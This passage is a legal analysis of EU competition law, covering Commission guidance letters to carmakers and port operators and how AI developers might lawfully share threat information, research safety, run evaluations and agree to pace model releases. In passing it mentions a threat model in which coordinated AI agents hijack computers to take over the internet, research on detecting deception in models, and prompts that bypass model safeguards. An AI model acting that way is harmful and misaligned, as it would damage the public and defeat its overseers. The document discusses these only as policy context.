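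It may have helped with the Commission too. Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025) found that the Commission's conditions for the group mirrored the German ones, and Arnold & Porter thought both of the Commission's letters closely resembled earlier guidance by the Dutch, Belgian and German authorities. A firm that has persuaded a national authority can approach the Commission with an argument and safeguards that one enforcer has already accepted.

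The companies evidently did not think the German decision was enough. If the Commission took six to seven months, they must have asked it for guidance around the end of 2024, roughly half a year after the German authority finished. They could hardly have asked much earlier, because the Commission normally refuses guidance while a national authority is examining the same agreement. Going to a national authority first can strengthen a request to the Commission, but it also delays that request. The Commission's letter came 13 months after the German decision.

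### The Commission's letter to the carmakers

The companies asked the Commission whether forming the group would comply with Article 101. According to Noerr, the Commission considered that it would, provided that the group kept to standards not developed specifically for cars and its members made up no more than 15% of total demand in the relevant licensing markets. Other carmakers and suppliers had to be able to join. Patent owners had to remain free to negotiate with individual members. Arnold & Porter add that patent owners may leave talks with the group at any time. The members could not share commercially sensitive information with each other.

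Like the German authority, the Commission accepted that the members' share exceeded 15% in the markets where they sell. It considered the effect in those markets negligible because licences cost little compared with a car. So firms above the 15% threshold can still get a favourable letter if they can explain why their agreement will not affect prices.

All of these points concern whether the group would restrict competition, which is the question under Article 101(1). The Commission does not seem to have needed the exemption in Article 101(3).

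The finding on market share depends heavily on how one defines the market. Suppose phone makers need licences for 1.2 billion devices a year and carmakers for 80 million vehicles. In a single market covering both, a group of every carmaker in the world would account for only about 6% of demand. But if car licences are a separate market, a group that makes a quarter of all cars has a 25% share, well above the threshold.

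ip fray argued that they are a separate market. Cars stay in use for about 15 years and phones for only a few. Carmakers also charge their customers for connectivity and use it to reduce their own servicing costs, and the two industries pay different royalties.

This objection has some merit. When competitors buy together, their bargaining power depends on what other customers the supplier could turn to. A steel mill that loses an order from a carmaker can sell the same steel to a builder. A patent owner can license its invention to phone makers and carmakers at the same time, so its income from phones does not replace royalties it fails to collect on cars. On that view, the 15% figure is a fairly poor measure of the group's bargaining power, and the most important safeguard is the owners' freedom to refuse joint talks. Its effectiveness depends on whether the members would negotiate seriously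 on their own after an owner had turned the group down.

The article also rejected the argument, common among supporters of such groups, that manufacturers should be allowed to combine because patent owners may lawfully combine their patents in a pool and offer a single licence. The patents in a pool do not compete with each other, because a manufacturer needs every essential patent, whereas carmakers do compete. This difference is a good reason not to approve negotiating groups merely because pools are lawful, but it does not show that a particular group would do harm. The German authority and the Commission both examined the group's own likely effects.

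The letter's practical value was uncertain when it appeared. ip fray expected no immediate effect on negotiations and reported that most of the car industry already had licences through Avanci. Whenever someone had asked at conferences whether the companies had formally set up the group, the answer had been no.

Its effect on general guidance may be larger. Bristows' *Some comfort at last* reported that the Commission had signalled that its revised guidelines on technology licensing might cover negotiating groups for the first time. Wolters Kluwer's *Buying into Buyer Cartels* describes a gradual normalisation of such groups and attributes it partly to the German carmakers' requests for approval. A few firms with a specific plan can thus prompt the Commission to clarify the law for everyone.

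### The letter to APM Terminals

APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk shipping group, asked about an agreement that it and several other European port operators had proposed in December 2024. The agreement concerned straddle and shuttle carriers, the vehicles that lift and move containers around a terminal. Most of those in European ports run on diesel. Battery-electric ones cost more, and one supplier's charging equipment may not work with another supplier's vehicles, so an operator that buys a few electric carriers can become tied to their manufacturer.

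To address both problems, the operators wanted to combine part of their future demand, which would give manufacturers a more predictable market. They also wanted to agree on minimum technical specifications so that chargers and vehicles from different suppliers would work together.

According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission saw no concern under Article 101 if the operators accepted three limits. Each operator had to remain free to buy equipment on its own. The operators had to cap the volume of their joint purchases to avoid harming suppliers. They could exchange competitively sensitive information only as far as the project strictly required.

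The last limit is looser than the one for the carmakers, who may not share such information at all. This is probably because operators can't easily pool orders for vehicles without revealing how many each wants and when. The carmakers' negotiating group, however, can ask for a royalty per car without telling its members how many cars each plans to build.

The port agreement was the first sustainability agreement to which the Commission applied its 2023 guidelines, according to A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025). The guidelines allow competitors to restrict competition for an environmental goal if they meet the four conditions of the exemption. The Commission concluded that the agreement raised no concerns with the safeguards in place, so it apparently did not have to test the environmental benefit against those conditions. It is still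 unclear how it would do so in a guidance letter.

MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025) reported that the Commission released a public version of the letter on 3 September 2025, eight weeks after issuing it. Until then, other firms with similar projects had little more than a press release to rely on.

### Who can rely on the letters

The Commission's promise not to fine firms that rely on a letter in good faith covers only the applicants. According to Noerr, the companies in the licensing group applied together, so all four should be protected. A&L Goodbody describe the port letter as a response to a request by APM Terminals. If the other port operators did not formally join that request, the wording of the promise does not cover them. The Commission would look unreasonable if it fined them for an agreement it had approved at their partner's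 request, but they would have less to rely on than APM Terminals.

Companies that join later are in a similar position. The Commission required the licensing group to stay open to other automotive firms, yet a carmaker that joins in 2027 will not have been an applicant. It could ask for its own letter, but the Commission might well reply that the 2025 letter had already answered the question, so it was no longer novel.

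Neither letter prevents a lawsuit. The most likely challenger to the licensing group is a patent owner who thinks that joint negotiation has reduced its royalties, and some patent owners are large companies with long experience of litigation. A national court would consider the favourable opinions of the Commission and the German authority but could disagree with both. A court or authority outside the EU would have even less reason to follow them. ip fray mentioned the United States, whose government it considered friendly to patent owners, as a possible challenger.

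### How the Commission chose its first cases

A request for guidance has to fit the Commission's enforcement priorities, which the 2022 notice does not state. The 2025 letters give the best indication so far of what they are.

Teresa Ribera, who succeeded Margrethe Vestager as competition commissioner, said of the carmakers' letter that companies pursuing the EU's strategic goals "should not be held back by uncertainty" about competition rules. She added that such arrangements could make the EU's car industry more competitive. The Commission also connected the licensing group to the EU's aim of net-zero emissions by 2050, reasoning that digital technologies contribute to decarbonisation. This connection is fairly loose, which suggests that a request need not serve an EU priority very directly.

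ip fray concluded from Ribera's statement that the Commission was using competition enforcement as a tool of industrial policy. It also found her reasoning illogical, since a group that any carmaker can join gives European ones no particular advantage. The second point is persuasive. The first may be true of which requests the Commission decides to answer, and the notice openly allows that, because it counts the interest of the EU as a reason to give guidance. It is less clear that policy changed the answer. The Commission based its conclusion on market shares, costs and safeguards, and the German authority had reached the same result on much the same grounds a year earlier.

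The letters also suggest that the Commission does not require complete novelty. The 2023 guidelines already contained a chapter on joint purchasing, with the 15% threshold. The licensing group was new because it applied joint purchasing to patents. Andreas Mundt, the German authority's president, said the authority was examining cooperation among licensees for the first time and "breaking new ground". The port agreement combined two familiar forms of cooperation, joint purchasing and technical standard-setting, for an environmental purpose. The Commission might have declined both requests under the stricter 2004 notice.

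Both projects were also relatively easy to approve. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) observed that both concern upstream buying and negotiating, and are open and voluntary. The carmakers would still compete to sell cars, and the port operators to handle containers. Neither group agreed to sell less or later, whereas AI developers that agreed to delay their models would be agreeing to sell later.

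A&L Goodbody considered the Commission's response reasonably prompt and thought it might encourage firms in other sectors, including defence, critical raw materials and AI. Seven months is quick by the standards of competition cases, but slow for firms that release new products several times a year. Arnold & Porter hoped the process would become faster as the Commission gained experience.

The Commission may since have issued a third letter. Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law* refers to separate guidance letters on three sustainability-focused arrangements, including the port agreement. The Commission does not have to publish refusals, so the published letters do not show how many firms asked for guidance or what kinds of agreement the Commission declined to assess.

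### The review of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission could issue both letters without a change in the law. But the EU would have to amend Regulation 1/2003 to let firms apply for decisions under Article 10, or to make guidance letters binding on national authorities and courts.

The Commission began evaluating the regulation in March 2022. It held public consultations and a workshop, and commissioned an outside study based on more than 250 interviews with in-house counsel and external lawyers. In September 2024, it published the results in a staff working document. In its announcement, carried by EU Reporter as *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), the Commission said the regulation and its implementing rules had played a crucial role in enforcement over 20 years.

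The consultation on possible changes ran from 10 July to 2 October 2025. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) kept the regulation's general objective of applying the competition rules effectively and uniformly, but also sought to reduce administrative burdens where this would not weaken enforcement. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) counted 73 respondents, including companies, law firms and associations. The Commission discussed the options further with them at a workshop on 15 December 2025.

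The debate seems to have been mostly about how authorities investigate and punish infringements. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* describes the revision as an effort to streamline investigations. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* (2026) reported that respondents could accept stronger powers for the Commission in return for tighter safeguards. It is unclear how many of them, if any, asked for better individual guidance or a more usable Article 10.

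A right to apply for a finding of inapplicability would also fit poorly with the aim of reducing administrative burdens, at least for the Commission, which would have to process every application. The Commission wanted to avoid this work when it abolished notification. A smaller change would be to state in Article 10 that the public interest can include clearing a new type of agreement that serves an important EU goal. Recital 14 already suggests something close to this.

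Another theme of the review, the risk of fragmented enforcement across the EU, might give the Commission a reason to start using Article 10. In February, Bonini (2026) reported in *Competition* that Ribera wanted to address this risk. In 2009, the Commission explained that it had never used Article 10 because national authorities were already applying the law consistently. That explanation is weaker if the Commission now doubts this. But the concern is partly about national laws on single-firm conduct, which member states may make stricter than EU law. A finding of inapplicability could not override those laws, so the Commission may see little use for Article 10 in solving this problem.

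### Whether a proposal has appeared

The Commission originally planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to a presentation it had circulated to member states (MLex, *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026*, 2025). The European Parliament was due to give its opinion in late 2026, and the member states would start to agree on the text in 2027. According to Bonini, the Commission intended to analyse its options until September 2026, which left almost no room for delay.

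That quarter ended on 30 September, and the Commission does not appear to have published the proposal in the two months since. Publication alone would not have changed anything for firms, because the Council must still adopt the revision after consulting the Parliament. Article 103 of the treaty sets this procedure and is also the legal basis of the original regulation. Even on the Commission's original timetable, a new version of Article 10 could not have taken effect before 2027.

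The 2022 notice is easier to change than Regulation 1/2003, because the Commission can revise it without the Council. The Commission could add a deadline, publish its reasons for refusing requests, or extend its promise on fines to every party to an agreement, including those that join later.

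## 2021 to 2026: AI developers ask to coordinate, and what general EU rules already allow

AI developers probably do not need a guidance letter for most of the safety cooperation they want. General rules that the Commission updated in 2023 allow rivals to warn each other about attacks, research safety together, test models by common methods and write shared standards, provided they keep sensitive business information out of it and stay free to compete. The rules do not give the same protection to a pacing agreement, in which developers slow, pause or set conditions on the development or release of models. Lawyers had made roughly this distinction well before September 2026, when the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace.

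### The legal debate before 2026

Researchers had long worried that developers in a race would neglect safety, and they had proposed many kinds of cooperation to prevent this. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) assessed fourteen of these proposals under Article 101 and concluded that developers could avoid serious problems if they structured their cooperation carefully. Hua was a practising competition lawyer, and Belfield worked at a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

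Their most difficult case was the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter, a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. (OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) A promise that one company makes alone is not an agreement, but if several close rivals agreed to adopt the clause, they would be agreeing not to compete with each other later. Hua and Belfield thought the rivals could breach Article 101 as soon as they agreed, even if the clause was never triggered. They advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt it.

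They also considered how a developer might carry out such a clause. A developer that decides entirely on its own to slow its research is probably outside the prohibition. If it coordinates the timing or method of the slowdown with the leading developer, it may be taking part in an infringement. Moving researchers to safety work is easier to defend than putting them on paid leave, because safety research produces a benefit that the parties can weigh against the lost competition. The benefits must also arise in the same product market as the harm, which is a difficulty for an agreement meant to protect everybody, including people who never use an AI model.

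Besides fining firms, the Commission can order them to end an agreement and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply. Microsoft incurred €280.5 million in such penalties in 2006. Hua and Belfield therefore considered it too simple to say that a rich developer might decide a fine was worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. They also expected complaints from developers that had fallen behind, some of which might have joined the early talks and kept notes.

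The advice to act unilaterally is sound, but it doesn't give developers what they would most want from a pacing agreement, which is assurance that if they slow down, their rivals will too.

Felstead took up that problem in November 2025. The paper concerns American law, but it describes in more detail how a joint pause might work. It draws on a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

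- Developers pause voluntarily, with no commitment and only public pressure to make them do so. Felstead saw little antitrust risk here, because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause. American courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to restrict output without weighing their benefits, so the risk is considerable.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when one model has failed. A court might still see a joint restriction on output, although the auditor's independence would help the developers argue for a fuller assessment.
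- A law or regulation requires the pause. Developers that comply with it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead thought that most other safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, and that uncertainty was the greater obstacle. In 2024, Anthropic had asked American regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits. The paper proposed several remedies. One was an exemption, based on a 2015 cybersecurity law, for sharing information about the risks of advanced models. Another was to amend the American statute on joint research, which does not protect restrictions on output, to cover transparent, time-limited safety pauses.

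The Commission renewed its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023, and the US agencies withdrew theirs in December 2024. Developers therefore had more official guidance on ordinary cooperation in the EU than in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) returned to the subject in June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Anthropic was concerned about AI systems that could design their own successors without human help.

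### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explained that he wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm this, rather than to stop. He was most worried about large groups of AI agents working together. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a group might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

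Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the freedom to publish their findings. Amodei suggested, as an alternative to a waiver, that the US government could mediate the safety talks between competitors. More than a thousand people at AI developers had already called in July for a way to pace development.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to Constantin. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed on 15 September, arguing that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely.

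This exchange might raise a question under Article 101. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission accepts that a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally not a concerted practice. But it does not rule one out when competitors respond with their own announcements, since the responses may be a way to reach a common understanding. The promise on evaluators seems fairly safe because it does not limit what either company sells. Agreeing in general terms that the industry should slow down is somewhat riskier, though far less specific than naming a date or a limit on capabilities. Developers would have a much weaker defence if they took turns announcing how long they would hold back their next models.

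On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, backed the call in her State of the Union address. She said the EU would arrange a discussion with the major AI developers about how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). She gave no date and did not name the companies. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

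Developers would be unwise to treat the speech as permission. Von der Leyen leads the Commission, which enforces Article 101, but a general offer of support is not the precise assurance that the Court of Justice required in *Schenker*. The planned discussion could be more useful, because the competition department could set ground rules for it in advance, as it did for the vaccine event in 2021.

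On 14 September, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned about the high concentration of economic power and presented European regulation as a way to identify quickly where AI might cause problems (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*, 2026). She also argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*, 2026). Law360 reported her remarks of 17 September under a headline about competition reducing AI risk. She did not rule out a safety agreement in any of these reported remarks, but given her concern about concentrated power, she is likely to examine any agreement among the largest developers closely and may prefer public rules to a private arrangement.

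The US government does not appear to have granted the waiver by early December, and the developers also faced the September lawsuit. Commentators disagreed about whether the industry needed special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing avenues left developers more room than the debate suggested. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented contributors' views on whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

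According to Constantin, nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance when Amodei published his essay. Developers could reasonably have started with the rules that apply without a request.

### What the 2023 rules offer

The Commission's research and development block exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, took effect in July 2023. It covers joint research, experiments and technical testing, whether or not the parties also plan to use the results together. The main conditions are as follows:

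- Every party must have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use.
- If the parties will use the results separately, each must also have access to the others' existing know-how where it cannot use the results without it.
- If the parties compete, their combined market share must be no more than 25% when they sign.
- The agreement must not contain a *hardcore restriction*, such as price-fixing or, with narrow exceptions, a limit on output or sales. The parties also may not prevent each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work has ended.

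An agreement that meets the block exemption's conditions is lawful under Article 101, and national authorities and courts must accept this. The exemption therefore gives developers much more protection than a guidance letter, and they do not have to disclose their plans to get it. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, for instance if the agreement would substantially restrict competition in innovation, but the withdrawal applies only to the future.

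The 2023 guidelines have less legal force. The Commission uses them to explain how it assesses joint research, information exchange, standard-setting and other cooperation, including agreements outside the block exemption. It would struggle to justify a fine for conduct that it describes as harmless in its own guidelines. National courts usually take the guidelines seriously but do not have to follow them.

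### Sharing threat information

Developers have good reasons to warn each other about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, an attempt to steal a model, or a test that nearly went wrong. Some already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary information-sharing arrangement in March 2025, according to Felstead.

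The main legal question is whether the information is *commercially sensitive*, meaning that it could reveal to a rival how the company intends to compete. The Commission's examples include prices, production capacity and features of future products that matter to customers. If a developer tells its rivals that a certain type of prompt makes several released models explain how to produce a nerve agent, it reveals very little about its commercial plans. But if the developer adds that it found the flaw in a model due out in March that writes code twice as well as its current one, it also gives them information about a future product.

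Hua and Belfield recommended that developers publish incident reports where they can, since public information raises no concern. Otherwise, they should share only what the safety purpose requires, preferably through a third party that combines and anonymises the reports. This will not always work for urgent threats, because a warning without technical details may be useless to the engineers responding to it, and old incidents are safer to discuss but less helpful. For urgent threats, developers could limit the details to security staff who have no role in pricing or product planning.

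They also have to decide separately how to respond. If one developer warns the others that a customer seems to be designing a weapon, each can close the customer's account on its own judgment. An agreement not to serve the customer would be a collective boycott, which needs a much stronger justification. The warning may also raise data protection issues, which competition guidance would not settle.

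The AI Act reduces the need for some direct exchanges between developers. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A report to a public authority is not an exchange between competitors, and the AI Office could pass on a warning to other developers without the commercial details.

Most threat sharing therefore seems manageable without a letter. Hua and Belfield gave similar advice about other forms of cooperation in which confidential information might pass between developers:

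| Cooperation | Main concern | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the computing power used in large projects | Computing power is a major cost, and the figures may show where a developer is heading | Have a third party combine and anonymise the figures |
| Lending researchers or engineers to a rival | They may carry confidential plans with them | Share only what the purpose strictly requires |
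| Paying people who find bias or safety flaws | Their reports may disclose a developer's technology | Limit confidential details in the reports |
| Giving rivals advance warning of a release | Rivals may gain the power to delay it | Give rivals no say over the release |
| Norms on publishing dangerous research | Strict norms may become an agreement to withhold products | Keep the norms voluntary |

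Advance warning of a release is the riskiest item in the table for the largest developers, because rivals would like to know a new model's release date and abilities. Telling an independent evaluator instead would achieve much of the safety benefit.

### Joint safety research

Joint research fits the block exemption better than any other type of cooperation. Two developers might study how to detect deception in a model, or build tools that show why it gave an answer. They would have to share the results in full, which should suit a project meant to make every model safer. They may be less willing to share existing know-how, since methods for controlling a model can reveal a lot about how its developer trained it.

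The market-share limit is likely to be the main obstacle. Two developers that each have 12% of the relevant market qualify, because their combined share is 24%. If a third developer with 10% joins, the share rises to 34% and they no longer qualify. A project that includes all the leading developers would almost certainly exceed the limit, although it might do more for safety than a small one. Hua and Belfield also pointed out that AI markets are hard to define, because products change quickly and some do not yet exist.

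If an agreement exceeds the limit, the parties have to assess it individually, but it is not unlawful for that reason alone. The Commission states in its guidelines that most research agreements do not restrict competition, especially if the work is at an early stage. Research without joint production, licensing or marketing rarely has harmful effects unless it significantly reduces competition to innovate.

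That exception matters here because safety is partly a selling point. A bank choosing a model for its customers will want one that does not leak data or follow a fraudster's instructions. If the leading developers agreed to do all research on these problems together, none of them could gain an advantage by doing it better, and progress might slow. They can largely avoid this by leaving each company free to run its own projects alongside the joint one.

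They should also be able to explain why working together helps. In the recitals to the block exemption, which Felstead quotes, the Commission says that joint research is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. For example, one developer might have better tools for inspecting models, and another a wider range of models to inspect. The case is weaker if the developers would all contribute much the same.

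A very cautious developer might also prefer to form a joint venture and seek formal merger clearance for it, as some companies did after 2004. Hua and Belfield advised the opposite, which was to structure a joint venture so that it stays outside EU merger control and avoids the closer scrutiny involved. A joint venture between developers falls under merger control only if it can operate as an independent business on a lasting basis, so a laboratory that does research only for its parent companies would probably not qualify.

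### Common evaluations

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Because the models were already public, neither company had to reveal much about its future products. Exercises like this and joint projects to design better tests should not need a letter.

Felstead saw the restriction to public models as a possible weakness, since developers would ideally find dangerous abilities before release. But a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the model can do and roughly when it will reach the market. The obvious solution is for an independent evaluator to run the tests and report the detailed results only to that model's developer, at least until release.

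The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised fit this approach. Neither company needs the other's consent to admit them. However, if the same organisation works inside both companies, confidential information could pass through it from one to the other. Competitors can breach Article 101 by exchanging information through a third party as well as directly. The evaluator could assign a separate team to each developer and have someone check reports for commercial details before anyone outside the team sees them.

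An evaluation agreement becomes much riskier once the parties also agree how they will act on the results. Suppose the three developers in the earlier example agree to use the same test of whether a model can help users with biological weapons, and to publish their scores. Customers get better information, and each developer still decides for itself whether to release its model. If the developers also agree that none of them will release a model that fails, the evaluation agreement becomes a pacing agreement.

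### Shared standards

Developers might also write a common standard for testing models, protecting them from theft or recording how they were built. The Commission's guidelines contain a safe harbour for such work. A standard normally does not restrict competition if four conditions are met:

1. Any competitor in the affected market can take part in writing it.
2. The procedure is transparent.
3. Nobody has an obligation to comply with the standard.
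4. Everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An AI safety standard could meet these conditions, but the developers would have to involve more than their closest rivals. A small company might be unable to afford a test that costs several million euros, even if the cost is trivial for a large one. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download could also struggle to meet a standard written for developers that control every copy. Both small companies and developers of downloadable models should be able to influence the text.

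The condition that nobody has to comply is the least convenient one for safety, because developers cannot bind each other to follow the standard under this safe harbour. Each developer can still adopt it and tell its customers so. The EU's soft safe harbour for sustainability standards is more generous here, because companies that choose to participate can accept binding requirements. Constantin wrote that the sustainability safe harbour is the only soft one the EU has created for standards between competitors, but that overlooks the general one.

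It is uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability. Developers could reasonably argue that it does, because the Commission defines the term broadly, to include respect for human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment. They would still have to leave each other free to apply stricter requirements and exchange only the sensitive information necessary for the standard. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less. A binding requirement to run certain tests might meet the price and quality condition if the tests were cheap and quick. Large developers that want a binding standard would have a sensible reason to ask the Commission for guidance.

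A safety standard should set a minimum that every developer remains free to exceed. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had technology that could reduce emissions below the legal limits but agreed not to compete on using it fully. An agreement among AI developers that none would advertise or offer stronger safeguards than the others would be similar.

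Standards that help developers comply with the law are easier to justify. Article 55 of the AI Act requires documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and refers to standardised protocols. Developers that work openly on such protocols can cite this legal duty, but only to justify agreeing on what it requires.

### Pacing agreements

A pacing agreement cannot rely on the research block exemption if it limits what the parties may release. A limit on output or sales is a hardcore restriction, and a single hardcore restriction removes the exemption from the whole agreement. Developers that added a promise to delay new models to an otherwise exempt research contract would therefore lose the exemption for the research as well. Separate contracts would be safer, although an authority could still examine them together if one depended on the other.

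There may be an exception for agreements to slow research, as opposed to releases. While a joint research project is under way, its members may agree not to do independent research in the same field. Smaller developers could perhaps agree to study a dangerous technique only together, and to suspend their own work on it until the project ended. This would require a genuine joint project in that field. Joint work on safety would not justify a ban on improving models in general, and the Commission warns in its guidelines against using a research agreement to disguise a cartel. The 25% limit would probably rule out this approach for the largest developers.

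The safe harbours for standards do not help much either. The general one covers only standards that companies are free to ignore, whereas the main point of a pacing agreement is to bind its members. The sustainability one allows binding commitments, and the Commission recognises that companies may use such standards to phase out harmful products. But leading developers would probably exceed its 20% limit on combined market share. They would then have to show that customers lose little in price or quality by waiting for a better model, which would be difficult if the delay lasted for months.

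The case against the carmakers is also an unhelpful precedent for AI developers, because the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object even though it concerned technical development rather than prices or market shares. When explaining the context of their own agreement, AI developers could rightly point out that the carmakers held back a technology that would have made their products cleaner, whereas a safety pause is meant to prevent harm. Still, in both cases competitors agree not to offer an improvement as soon as they can.

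Hua and Belfield mentioned another possible defence, based on *Wouters*, a case about rules for Dutch lawyers. The Court of Justice accepted that a rule restricting competition can fall outside Article 101(1) if it is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as the proper practice of a profession. Hua and Belfield noted that the circumstances differed from those of AI developers, particularly because the rule had a public-law character. The Court narrowed the defence in December 2023, when it held in *European Superleague Company* that the defence is not available for conduct that restricts competition by object. A pacing agreement that fell into that category would need the exemption in Article 101(3).

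The four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett described would fare somewhat differently in the EU. A voluntary pause remains the safest private option, but developers would have to avoid discussing it with each other. If they privately exchanged plans and acted on what they learned, that could be a concerted practice even without a commitment. A contract to pause would clearly fall within Article 101(1).

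Signing separate contracts with a mutual auditor would probably help developers less than it appears to. If each developer signs knowing that the others have accepted the same terms, an authority could easily find a common plan. The auditor's independence would still be valuable because it keeps each developer's confidential information from the others and makes it harder for a developer to trigger a pause for commercial reasons. Even with an independent auditor, however, one company's failed test would stop another company from selling.

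A legal requirement would solve the problem most completely, and the EU already has some power to impose one. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission would have to justify such a measure under the Act, and it cannot use the power just to approve a timetable the industry prefers.

If developers want to negotiate the timetable themselves, they have to assess the agreement individually or persuade the Commission to do so. The 2022 notice requires the question to be novel, which they should be able to show easily.

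## Testing the routes on an agreement to delay risky models

Three developers that wanted to delay risky models together could ask the Commission for a guidance letter, hope for a finding of inapplicability, or press for a crisis framework like the one from 2020. Of these, they could request only the guidance letter today. It would greatly reduce the risk of a Commission fine but do fairly little about the other risks. None of the three routes would prevent a lawsuit in the United States.

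Suppose the three developers have drafted, but not yet signed, a contract that bars each of them from releasing a model above a set capability level until the model passes a safety evaluation all three helped design. The evaluation takes about three months, and the contract has no end date. Together, the developers account for 60% of European sales of the most capable models.

This is milder than the pause Alaga and Schuett proposed, because a failed test delays only the developer whose model failed. But each developer would still be promising its rivals that it will delay sales if its model fails. Because the promise is binding and the three have a combined 60% share, they could not rely on the research block exemption, and probably not on the safe harbours for standards either.

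### Whether the Commission would answer

The developers could easily show that their question is novel if they asked a precise one. The Commission might answer a general question about safety cooperation by pointing to its 2023 guidelines, which already cover common standards. Two narrower questions have no clear answer in EU law. One is whether a joint promise not to release untested models restricts competition by object. The other is whether a lower risk of disaster counts as a benefit under Article 101(3) when many of the people it protects never use the product.

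A draft contract should show that planning is sufficiently advanced, provided it names the evaluator, the tests that define the capability level and the score needed to pass. This may be difficult for AI developers, because the right tests for next year's models may not exist yet. If the contract left the tests for a committee to write later, the Commission could treat that part of the request as hypothetical and refuse to consider it.

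They would also have a good argument that an answer serves the EU's interest, because von der Leyen has offered to support efforts to slow down and other developers might copy the agreement. But Ribera has stressed the dangers of concentrated economic power, and her department would handle the request.

The American lawsuit over the September statements would not prevent a request for guidance from the European Commission, because pending cases normally rule out guidance only if they are in the EU. A customer who sued over the agreement in Amsterdam or Munich could block the request.

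Even if the Commission accepted the request, it might answer only part of it. It could approve the shared evaluation, which resembles ordinary standard-setting, without addressing the promise to hold models back, which worries the developers more.

### What the developers would have to disclose

To show what difference the agreement makes, each developer would have to tell the Commission which models it would release without it, and when. The other two developers must not see these plans, so each should submit its own in a separate confidential annex.

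The request might also contain dangerous information. The Commission can hardly assess a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons without knowing roughly what the test measures, and it may share the request with the national authorities. Officials would have to keep the request secret. But when the Commission prepares the public version of a letter, the notice only requires it to consider the applicants' business secrets, and a method of measuring progress towards a weapon may not count as one. The developers should use the confidential talks before the request to settle which technical details the Commission needs.

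The developers' own assessment of how Article 101 applies may be the most awkward document. An honest assessment would probably concede that the contract restricts competition and then argue for the exemption, and American plaintiffs could ask a court to order the developers to hand it over. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google already present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

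Asking may still be reasonable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies seeking an exemption. The plaintiffs would find it harder to infer bad intent from a request to the Commission if the developers had waited for the answer before delaying any models.

### What the developers would have to prove

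To approve the whole contract, the Commission would probably have to apply the exemption, which it apparently did not need for either of the 2025 letters. The developers would struggle most to show that the agreement is indispensable, because each could test its own models before release without one.

The developers would reply that none of them can wait alone without falling behind, and they have some evidence for this. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the developers would have to rely on this statement in Brussels while the American plaintiffs, as Huamani reports, cite it in California as a sign that coordination began months before Amodei's essay.

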